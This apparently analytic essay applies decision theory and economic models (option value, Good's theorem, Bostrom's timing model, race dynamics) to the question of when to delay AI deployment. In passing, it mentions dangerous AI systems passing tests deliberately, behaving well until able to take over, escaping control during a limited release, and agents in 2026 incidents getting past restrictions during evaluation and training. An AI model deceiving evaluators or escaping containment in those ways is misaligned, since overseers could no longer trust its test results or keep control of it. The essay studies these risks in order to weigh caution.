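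A small chance that the sceptics are wrong can matter a lot. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an estimate of 0.12% and gives the remaining 5% to the concerned group's estimate of 20%. Her combined probability is about 1.1%, just over the threshold in the worked example. Insurance decisions are similar. In Rendall's calculation, a homeowner gives 60% weight to an adviser who puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and 40% weight to one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The combined chance is 0.046%. If the extra insurance is worth $500,000 after a fire, its expected value is $230, so the homeowner should buy it for $200 despite thinking the more optimistic adviser is probably right.

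The objection does apply to some arguments for precaution. At a probability of one in a million, the developer in the worked example should deploy. If someone raises the loss from 1,000 to more than 10 million by counting possible future people, the answer changes, and they can raise the loss again if one in a million seems too high. At that point the argument is a Pascal's mugging, even if the person making it is sincere.

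Someone can also get the same result by raising the probability. A person might say 1% because it sounds modest or because she can't rule out the catastrophe, even though she has no reason to prefer that figure to one in a million. In the worked example, choosing 1% this way would be enough to stop deployment, and no forecasting record could show that the figure was unfounded. She should have to support the 1% with reasons, such as a step in Carlsmith's argument or a safety test result, that wouldn't equally support 1% for any invented disaster.

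## When waiting for information is worth its cost

A developer who doubts her estimate of the risk can put off the decision and run more tests. In the worked example, she loses 2 for each period she waits. Waiting a period is worthwhile only if the result might change what she does and she can expect to gain more than 2 from the change.

### Free information

In 1967 I. J. Good, the mathematician who had written about self-improving machines, proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose you would choose act A if you had to decide without looking. If you look first, you will see one of several possible results, and after each one you can pick whichever act then seems best. You can still pick A, so after every result you can expect to do at least as well as A would. Averaging over the possible results gives:

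sum of [P(result) × value of the best act given that result] ≥ value of A

The difference between the two sides is the value of information, or how much better you can expect the decision to turn out if you learn the fact first. The difference is zero if A would remain the best act after every result, so information has value only if it might change the decision.

Others saw this before Good. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) credits the statistician L. J. Savage with a 1954 proof. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

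The proof has several conditions, and AI developers could easily break most of them. The information has to be free, which rules out a test that takes six months or might let the system escape. The decision-maker has to choose by expected value, revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and have the same choices after getting the information as before. A company that has already announced a launch date may find it much harder to call off the launch. Gathering the information also mustn't change what she is trying to learn about. If engineers retrain a system each time it fails a test, they create a different system, and they may have taught it only to pass the test.

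Good also assumed that people are certain of what they have observed. Graves proved the same result for people who aren't, such as an evaluator who reads an ambiguous log and is then 80% sure that the agent was scheming. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what the proof assumes. When one of those assumptions fails, information may still help, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it won't do harm.

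### What a test is worth

Suppose the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2. Not deploying has a value of 0, so without more information she should not deploy.

A perfect test would change that, because she could deploy the system if it is safe, which has a 98% chance, and scrap it otherwise. Waiting for the test is worth 0.98 × 10 − 2, or 7.8.

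Now suppose the test catches only 60% of dangerous systems and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. She will deploy if the system passes. The chance that it is safe and passes is 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2%, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. The expected value of waiting for this test is:

0.882 × 10 − 0.008 × 1,000 − 2 = −1.18

That is worse than refusing at once. The test has some value, since a pass would lower the risk from 2% to 0.9%, just under the threshold of about 1%. But at 0.9% deploying is barely better than refusing, so the gain is smaller than the loss from the delay. If the test caught 90% of dangerous systems, with the same rate of false alarms, waiting would be worth about 4.8. False alarms matter much less than missed dangerous systems in this example, because each false alarm forfeits only 10.

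The value of a test also depends on the developer's prior. If her prior is 5%, the weaker test is worth nothing even if it is free, because a pass would lower the risk only to 2.3% and she would still refuse. Waiting one period for that test is worthwhile only if her prior is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. For the 90% test the range is about 0.3% to 6.4%, and for a perfect test it is 0.2% to 80%. People with very different priors can therefore agree to wait for a very good test, but a mediocre one is worth waiting for only if the decision was already close.

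All of this assumes she knows how good the test is. Researchers can measure a catch rate on flaws they planted themselves, or on weaker models, but not on superintelligent systems that are trying to pass. Suppose she believes the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, but it really catches 30%. If she deploys after a pass, the expected value of the whole plan is 0.882 × 10 − 0.014 × 1,000 − 2, or about −7.2. She would have done better to refuse without testing. Good's theorem would not rule out such a loss even if the test were free, because she is revising her beliefs with the wrong likelihoods.

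### A higher bar for irreversible acts

Two 1974 papers applied the value of information to irreversible projects. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that damages the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers showed that if people will learn more later, a positive expected value is not enough to justify an irreversible project.

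*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a simple example. A project costs 1 now and will later pay either 2 or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected value is 0, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors neither going ahead nor dropping it. But even someone with no aversion to risk can expect to gain by waiting until the payoff is known. They would pay the 1 only if the project will pay 2, so their expected gain is 0.5 (slightly less after discounting, because the gain comes later).

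The argument for waiting holds only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, as the OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If people could recall a deployed system and repair all the damage, the developer could deploy first and correct her mistake later. And if she will never learn anything new, keeping the choice open won't help her make a better decision.

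In the worked example, the developer should deploy whenever the risk is below about 1% if she can't learn more about it by waiting. If a perfect test will be ready after one period, she should deploy immediately only if the risk is below 0.2%. At a risk of 0.5%, deploying now is worth 4.95, but waiting for the test is worth 7.95.

The chance of learning more is also a reason not to refuse permanently. She would have refused at 2%, and without hesitation at Irving's 50%, yet even at 50% waiting for a perfect test is worth 3. An irreversible ban would lose that 3, just as early deployment would.

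### Two meanings of option value

Economists measure the gain from keeping a choice open in two ways, and people often call both of them "option value". Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version, which Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, analysed further, is quasi-option value. In Traeger's formulation:

quasi-option value = value of waiting if you will learn something − value of waiting if you won't

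In both terms you wait and may still go ahead later, so quasi-option value measures only what learning adds. It cannot be negative if you use what you learn well.

The other version comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) compared business investments with financial options:

Dixit-Pindyck option value = best you can do if you may wait and learn − best you can do if it is now or never

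The Dixit-Pindyck value includes the cost of waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100, permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $600. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth about $773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, about $173.

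Quasi-option value is measured against waiting a year and still not knowing the price. The owner would still build, a year late, for a value of about $545, so the quasi-option value is about $227. The two figures differ by about $55, which the owner loses by building a year late without learning anything.

The difference matters because quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. At a 2% risk, waiting has an expected value of −1.2 with the 60% test and −2 without any test, so the quasi-option value is about 0.8. But the developer's best choice is to refuse immediately, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. Defending a pause on the grounds that we would learn something shows only that the quasi-option value is positive. The defender also needs to show that what we would learn is worth what is lost by pausing.

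Specialists have confused the two as well. Fisher argued in 2000 that they were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a second part, the gain or loss from postponement itself, regardless of what people learn. In the widget example, the second part is the loss of $55.

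### When nothing can be learned

The table compares the developer's choices at two levels of risk. Both imperfect tests have a 10% rate of false alarms.

| Choice | Value at a 2% risk | Value at a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −10.20 | 4.95 |
| Refuse now | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn nothing | −2.00 | 2.95 |
| Wait for a test that catches 60% | −1.18 | 4.96 |
| Wait for a test that catches 90% | 4.82 | 6.46 |
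| Wait for a perfect test | 7.80 | 7.95 |

The third row applies to a hypothesis that cannot be tested at all before harm occurs. Waiting and learning nothing is worse than refusing at a 2% risk, and worse than deploying at 0.5%. It is not the best choice at any level of risk, because the developer ends the period with the same prior, makes the same decision, and has lost 2 by delaying.

Neither side of the debate can rely on waiting for evidence if the danger can't be confirmed before harm occurs. Opponents of regulation who want governments to hold off until there is better evidence are in effect proposing to go ahead on a low prior probability of danger. They may be right to, but they should defend that prior. Supporters of a pause who want to stop until we know whether superintelligence is safe are in effect proposing to refuse the technology, since a pause has no natural end if nobody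 can find out. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that groups may exploit a lack of scientific evidence to promote their own interests, and endless requests for more research would be a convenient way for either side to do that.

Irving says both that nobody will settle the question in time and that AI development should pause now. These claims are consistent because, at his 50% estimate, the developer should refuse even with no prospect of an answer. But he can't also defend the pause by saying it would bring a decisive answer, unless he expects substitutes for the dangerous test to work better than his pessimism about timing suggests.

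Suppose the developer has only a chance q of getting a perfect test during the period, and otherwise learns nothing. At a 2% risk, waiting is worth q × 9.8 − 2, which is positive if q is above about 20%. At 0.5%, she gives up a good deployment by waiting, so q has to be above 40%. If a period passes without a test, she should ask again whether q is high enough. Several failures in a row would suggest that the problem is harder than she thought. Once q falls below the break-even level, with no better prospect later, she should stop waiting and either refuse or deploy.

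Even if a perfect test is certain to arrive, she should wait only so long for it. At 2%, four periods of delay leave her with 1.8, and a fifth would eliminate the gain. At 0.5%, she should wait no more than two periods. The more optimistic developer should wait less because she loses more from delay and expects less harm from a mistake.

### Delay that lowers the risk

So far, delay has only helped the developer find out whether the system is dangerous. She could also use the time to make it less dangerous. Suppose that a period of safety work would cut the risk from 2% to 0.2%. She would then deploy, and the expected value of waiting is:

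0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 1,000 − 2 = 5.98

That is almost 6 better than refusing, although she learns nothing about whether the original system would have caused a catastrophe. If the starting risk were 0.5% and the work also removed nine tenths of it, waiting would be worth about 7.5, compared with 4.95 for deploying now. The quasi-option value is zero in both cases, so the whole gain comes from postponement, in Mensink and Requate's terms.

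Delaying a system to find out whether it is dangerous makes less sense if no test can confirm the risk, but delay can still give engineers time to make the system safer. A doctor who can't tell which patients carry an infection can still wash her hands. Similarly, engineers might improve a system's monitoring, limit what it can access, or switch to a slower training method that is less likely to produce bad aims, without knowing whether that system needed it.

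Safety work is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough. In the worked example, one period of work on a system with a 2% risk must bring the risk below about 0.8%. Halving the risk to 1% would leave deployment with an expected value of −0.1, so the developer would still refuse to deploy and would have wasted 2. If the risk starts at 50%, the work must remove more than 98% of it. Given Irving's estimate, a pause for a few months of ordinary safety work looks inadequate unless the work leads to something much better than current methods.

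She also has to know that the risk has fallen, but if she can't test for the danger before harm occurs, she can't test the claim that engineers have removed nine tenths of it either. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the work succeeded, and a 20% chance that it did nothing and the risk is still 2%. Her estimate after the work is then 0.56%, and waiting is worth about 2.3, not 6. If she thinks success and failure are equally likely, her estimate is 1.1% and she shouldn't deploy at all. So even the value of delaying for safety work depends partly on learning whether the work helped. People can often gather that evidence in pieces, for example by checking whether a new monitoring system catches attempts that the old one missed.

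### When the choice is how much, not whether

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined how far the irreversibility argument extends. The argument always holds for an all-or-nothing act. Someone who has committed to the irreversible act can't use later information, so the value of the act doesn't depend on how good that information would be. Better information can only raise the value of keeping the choice open. Anyone who would wait for a poor test should therefore also wait for a better one at the same cost.

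Many decisions, however, are about quantity, such as how fast a government lets companies expand the use of AI, or how many customers a company gives a model to this year. Epstein showed that the argument sometimes still applies to these decisions. For example, a planner who is unsure how much farmland people will need should pave less of it now if she expects to learn more before the next round of road building.

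The irreversibility argument fails in an example about saving. A person divides her wealth between spending now and spending in two later periods, and before her second decision she will learn something about the return on her savings. She can't recover money she has spent, so the argument seems to imply that she should spend less now. But better information will also help her manage whatever she has saved, which gives her a reason to spend more now. The result depends on her coefficient of risk aversion, the measure Jones used for how quickly the gains from extra consumption shrink. The prospect of better information leads her to save more if the coefficient is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

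Epstein's general condition concerns how much a slightly larger first step changes the value of the best later decision. This change, the slope, varies with the probabilities that someone might hold after seeing the evidence. If the slope is a convex function of those probabilities (one that curves upwards), better information calls for a larger first step, and if it is concave, a smaller one. If it is neither, the effect of better information depends on the particular evidence.

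Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this to a product that may be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and the harm depends on how much has accumulated. Between the periods, scientists may learn how harmful it is. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that face the same risk today to find out whether the one that expects its scientists to learn more should consume less now.

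Whether the prospect of better information leads people to consume less today depends on their absolute risk aversion, A, and their absolute prudence, P. A describes how strongly they dislike a gamble, and P describes how much they save when their future becomes riskier. Better information makes the future better on average, which encourages consumption today. It also makes future choices more variable, since people will take on more exposure after good news and less after bad news, and prudent people respond by consuming less today. The second effect is stronger if P is greater than 2A.

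For people with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion γ and consumption x, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x. The condition P > 2A then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's example. Gollier and colleagues report that empirical estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, a range too wide to establish whether the condition holds.

They also ran simulations in which they gradually increased how much scientists would learn. With γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative case cut early consumption from 10 to 4. It fell to less than 2 when they added the constraint that people can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. With γ at 1, information made no difference until that constraint began to bind. With γ at 2 and no constraint, better information increased early consumption. With the constraint, the two effects opposed each other, and early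 consumption fell over part of the range and rose over another.

Jones used coefficients of 2 and 3 to get his lower limits on acceptable risk. A high coefficient supports caution in his model and the opposite in this one because Jones asked how much risk people should accept, while Gollier and colleagues asked how that amount should change if people expect to know more later. Someone with a coefficient of 2 can want very little exposure to AI risk, yet accept slightly more today than they otherwise would because they expect better science later.

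Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think these exceptions have received too much attention. They argue that the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility argument, so it may hold even when they fail. They also used preferences that separate dislike of risk from unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, which the standard model ties together. In their simulations of the saving example, the argument failed only when people were unwilling to shift consumption, regardless of how much they disliked risk. Their first point does little to refute Gollier and colleagues, who wanted a condition that guarantees the answer whatever the evidence turns out to be. But Narain and colleagues are right that the argument can hold in a particular problem without that guarantee.

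The exceptions matter little for a single decision to deploy a system that might permanently escape control, because that choice is close to all-or-nothing and Epstein's first result applies. They are more relevant to proposals for slowing the general spread of AI. People who argue for slowing down because we will soon know more are relying on an assumption about preferences that they rarely mention.

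### When waiting is irreversible too, or learning requires deployment

The irreversibility argument favours the choice that is easier to undo, which isn't always delay. A pause can also cause irreversible losses, such as deaths from a disease that a new system would have helped to cure. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. In climate economics, Charles Kolstad pointed out that money invested in pollution control is also hard to recover if the pollution turns out to be harmless. When both choices risk irreversible losses, the developer has to compare how large and how likely those losses are. The prospect of learning more is a reason against whichever choice would leave her less able to use what she learns.

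A more serious limit is that waiting may not yield much information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption may not hold for AI. Barnett and colleagues believe that developers learn how to control models mainly by releasing them and fixing what goes wrong. If so, a developer who waits may learn very little, and the quasi-option value of waiting would be close to zero.

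For weak systems this is a good argument for releasing them, since people can recover from whatever goes wrong. For a system that might be catastrophic, the information has a price of its own. Suppose the developer could run a limited release that costs no time and reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous, but a dangerous system has a 10% chance of escaping during it. At a 2% risk, the expected value is:

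0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 7.8

That equals the value of waiting for a perfect test, because the chance of escape lowers her expected payoff by 2, as much as a period of delay does. If a dangerous system has an even chance of escaping, the limited release is worth −0.2 and she should refuse. To choose between them, she needs to estimate how well the limits would hold against a system that tries to escape, and she can't get a decisive estimate without running the release.

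## Economic models of delaying AI

Economists who have modelled how fast society should adopt AI also disagree about whether people can learn about a technology without using it. Their advice ranges from decades of gradual adoption to an almost immediate launch. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how people learn and which steps can be reversed.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors that all start with an old technology. A new technology improves faster, and any sector can switch to it. But it may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and each has some chance of being unable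 to switch back. For example, schools that have adopted language models may not be able to get rid of them, even if they find that students learn less.

Society learns whether a disaster will happen by waiting. If the technology is dangerous, disaster is equally likely to strike in any year, so each year without one slightly lowers the probability that it will ever happen. In the model's numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

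A sector should switch when:

yearly gain from switching > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

The loss varies by sector. Sectors with little to lose should switch first, and the rest should follow as the probability of disaster falls. In this example, if every sector switched at once and disaster struck, half would be stuck, including many where the damage is worst.

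The old technology in the example improves by 2% a year. The table shows how many sectors should have switched to the new one, according to Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, if it improves by 2.6% or 3.8%.

| Quiet years so far | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
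| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Faster growth speeds up adoption slightly at first, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, but slows it afterward.

Faster growth calls for slower adoption partly because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times the first year's damage, and damage that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a sector that switches a few years late still gets nearly all of them. The sector may never escape the damage if it switches too early. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption might be better if people could prevent the harmful uses.

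In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for everyone else. A tax on each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without damage.

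Acemoglu and Lensman's argument assumes that years without a disaster are evidence of safety, because their model gives a dangerous technology the same 5% chance of being exposed as dangerous every year. Defenders of the one-try argument think such years are almost no evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster stayed at its initial 1% a year however long people waited, only about 9% of sectors should have switched to the new technology after 60 years in the slower-growing case. In this model, people who can't learn by waiting should be more cautious, because their estimate of the risk never falls.

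### Learning by using

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops the assumption that people learn about AI's harms just by waiting. In the model, people discover whether AI is harmful only by using it, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose AI is worth 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and −20 if it is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is 40%. Using it for one period has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. But a society that uses it fully in the first period will know by the second whether it is harmful, and can stop if it is. The second period then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6, so starting now is worth 4 overall. Holding back is worth 0, and the society does not learn whether AI is harmful.

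This works because people can stop using AI. If they can't reverse adoption, they have to weigh what they would learn against the harm they would be stuck with. The table shows what share of possible AI use they should adopt in the first period, ignoring discounting.

| Probability that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If people learn by use and can reverse it | If people learn by use and cannot reverse it |
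|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's model. Two of the formulas in his January 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra, but they don't affect the argument.)

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. People who put the risk at 25% would adopt AI for every possible use if they couldn't learn more, but when they can, it is better to hold back a quarter of those uses until they know more. At 35%, they would adopt none without the prospect of learning, but with it, adopting nearly half is worthwhile as an experiment.

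Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can learn about a technology without anyone adopting it, which Gans calls "lab learning". With lab learning, there is never a reason to adopt early to learn more, and there may be a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible. Gans thinks lab learning works well for physical products but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test could easily detect the loss of motivation and miss the new ways to learn.

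That argument is good for the harms Gans has in mind, which are lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats. He points out that they resemble the harms people feared from earlier information technology. He also wants governments to fund several kinds of AI, because a regulator who discovers a harm late may otherwise find that nobody has developed a safer alternative.

The argument fails when the only way to discover the harm is to suffer the catastrophe. In Gans's model, a little use does a little damage, and someone is still in charge afterwards. Suppose the developer in the worked example puts the risk at 2% and can first run a trial with a tenth of the system's users, which will reveal whether the system is safe. If a tenth of the use does a tenth of the damage, the trial has an expected value of about −1. Releasing the system to everyone if it proves safe adds 9.8, so the plan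 is worth about 8.8.

But a system that can escape control may need only one opening, in which case the small trial risks the full loss of 1,000:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 10 = −9.22

The trial still produces a result, but a bad result comes too late to act on. The incidents of 2026 were closer to the situation Gans describes, because people learned from running the agents and the damage was small enough for them to act on what they learned.

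### Launching early to save lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the effect of delay by the lives lost or saved. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He thinks this is a better comparison than the common one to Russian roulette, because people who decline to play Russian roulette are safe, while everyone alive today is going to die anyway.

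His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

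(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, which follows from the earlier threshold formula with a benefit of 1,360 years and a loss of 40 years.

Nobody learns anything in this version, and the result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The limit also depends on giving full weight to years in the distant future. A discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom tries in his later models, would make the 40 years worth about 18 and the 1,400 years worth about 33. The limit would then fall to 44%, which is still a very high risk but less than half the figure that attracted attention.

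People can also launch later, when the risk may be lower. In Bostrom's basic timing model, delay helps only because safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Its cost is that about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. Ignoring the few deaths that would still happen after a successful launch, it is worth waiting as long as:

yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe > yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded

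The table applies his formula to two starting risks, Irving's 50% and the 5% that was the median among AI researchers in 2023.

| How much of the remaining risk research removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at that launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | none |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 7 months |
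| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 8 months |

Very slow progress in reducing the risk favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. If research removes 1% of a 50% risk in a year, the risk falls by only half a percentage point, while people lose about 1.25 percentage points of their chance of living to see a successful launch. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch, because most of the risk is gone within two years. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress, when research reduces the risk enough to justify waiting but takes years to do so. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, people should never launch.

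Using this model requires knowing both the risk and how fast it is falling. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which the starting risk could be anything from 1% to 99% and researchers learn about it from tests. He assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Systems with risks of 10% and 20% pass 90% and 80% of the time, so a pass barely distinguishes them, but a system with a 99% risk almost always fails. Under this assumption, the most dangerous systems are the easiest to catch. People who think a dangerous AI would behave well until it could take over expect the opposite, because such a system would pass every test.

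### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that.

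A year of delay therefore improves safety most just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. If people could choose the whole schedule, it would sometimes be best to speed up the early stage to reach the stage when delay helps most sooner.

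Bostrom's plan requires developers to keep a dangerous system under control while they study it. The incidents of 2026 didn't involve a superintelligence, but the agents got past their restrictions during evaluation and training, when the plan depends on containment. If building and running the system is already dangerous, a pause before deployment comes too late.

A pause also requires someone able to carry it out. A developer ahead of its rivals could use its lead to work on safety, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart. Longer pauses need governments, and he lists many ways for them to go wrong. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again. The work might move to the military or to less careful countries.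 Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. The pause might also never end. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list is more a reason to design a pause carefully than an estimate of whether one would help.

### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that this analysis counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this. He leaves future generations to later work and notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be justified for their sake if the delays reduced existential risk. Häggström calls this limit on the paper's scope a "deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will act on the conclusion while Bostrom can say he never recommended it.

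Future people could change the answer completely. Suppose we value their existence as much as F extra years of life for each person alive today, and suppose they will exist unless AI kills everyone. The highest acceptable risk is then:

1,360 / (1,400 + F)

The limit falls from 97% to 49% if F is 1,400, and to about 1% if F is a hundred times larger. Bostrom would reply that humanity may not survive without superintelligence either, since it faces other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce. Accounting for those dangers would raise the limit, but would require estimating how large they are.

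Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom does allow for people who dislike gambling with their lives, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26 from studies in health economics. In the simple comparison of 40 years with 1,400, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to about 93%. But no study has observed people choosing between ordinary lifespans and ones of 1,400 years, so Häggström has good reason to distrust the number.

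Bostrom also considers people's concern for one another. A grandmother might accept a delay in AI for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want to hurry for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still ignores people who, like him, care about generations not yet born.

Häggström's last objection is about consent. Surgeons operate on patients who have agreed to it, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launches it. He doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

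Bostrom doesn't answer this directly in his paper, though he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also stresses that about 170,000 people die every day under present conditions, and his defenders could add that those people never agreed to wait. But a vote would let them object to waiting. By his account, people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so some of them might well vote for it, and the majority's choice can't be assumed in advance.

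### Is it harder to undo a law or a launch?

Some opponents of AI regulation use option value to argue for delaying laws instead of delaying AI. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company with a real option may make an investment later but doesn't have to. Rinehart argues that regulators who hold back can likewise still act once they see where problems arise, whereas a law written too early may address the wrong problems.

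He adds that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated. The United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He concedes that waiting leaves companies uncertain about the rules, and that many would prefer clear ones.

Keeping the option to legislate later is valuable only if an early law is hard to undo. Rinehart implies that it is but doesn't argue for it, though he could have made a decent case. Collingridge's point about technologies applies to laws too, since companies organise their work around a rule and some of them come to benefit from it. A law can also delay a medical treatment, and repealing the law won't bring back patients who died waiting. Still, legislators can amend a law, repeal it or give it an expiry date, whereas nobody can reverse a permanent loss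 of human control over an AI system.

Under the threshold formula, a law that is hard to repeal needs much stronger evidence than one that is easy to repeal, even though repealing it is still far easier than undoing the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a law would prevent it. If no catastrophe is coming, the law holds back one safe system worth 10 units before legislators repeal it. The threshold is then about 1%, as in the worked example. If repeal takes so long that the law holds back ten safe systems, the lost benefit is 100 units and the threshold rises to 100/1,100, or about 9%.

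Rinehart's argument also requires regulators to learn something while they wait. They often will when a product is faulty or a hiring program discriminates, because the victims can complain and regulators can then act. For existential risks, he says detection is more important than prevention. That would make sense if detection came early enough to prevent the disaster, but not if the first unmistakable sign were the disaster itself.

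### Why rivals may not wait

All these models have a single decision-maker who can choose to delay, but Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) considers two rivals racing to deploy AGI. Each can make it safer by spending longer on research, but whoever deploys first wins most or all of the prize. If the system turns out to be misaligned, both suffer an irreversible catastrophe.

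Let π be the probability that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, D the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the expected values are:

deploying first = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

coming second = −(1 − π) × D

Suppose the prize is 10, the system is 95% likely to be safe, a catastrophe costs each rival 1,000, and deploying costs 2. Deploying first has an expected value of 9.5 − 50 − 2, or −42.5, and coming second has an expected value of −50. Both rivals would be better off if neither deployed, which is worth 0, but each would rather go first if it expects the other to deploy.

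The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect that choice, because the expected loss of 50 appears in both lines and cancels out when a rival compares them. Going first would still be better by 7.5 if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make rivals race but too small to justify the risk. In this example, it runs from about 2.1 to 54.7. A catastrophe ten times worse would raise the upper end to about 528, so a worse catastrophe makes it more likely that rivals will deploy at a negative expected value. A follow-up paper, Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), derives the exact conditions under which the region exists. If the winner takes everything, any expected loss from catastrophe, however small, creates a suicide region.

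Developers race harder when they fear that a rival is careless, so those who worry most about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its own system is 95% likely to be safe and its rival's only 90%, the expected value of finishing second is −100, and that of finishing first is 57.5 higher.

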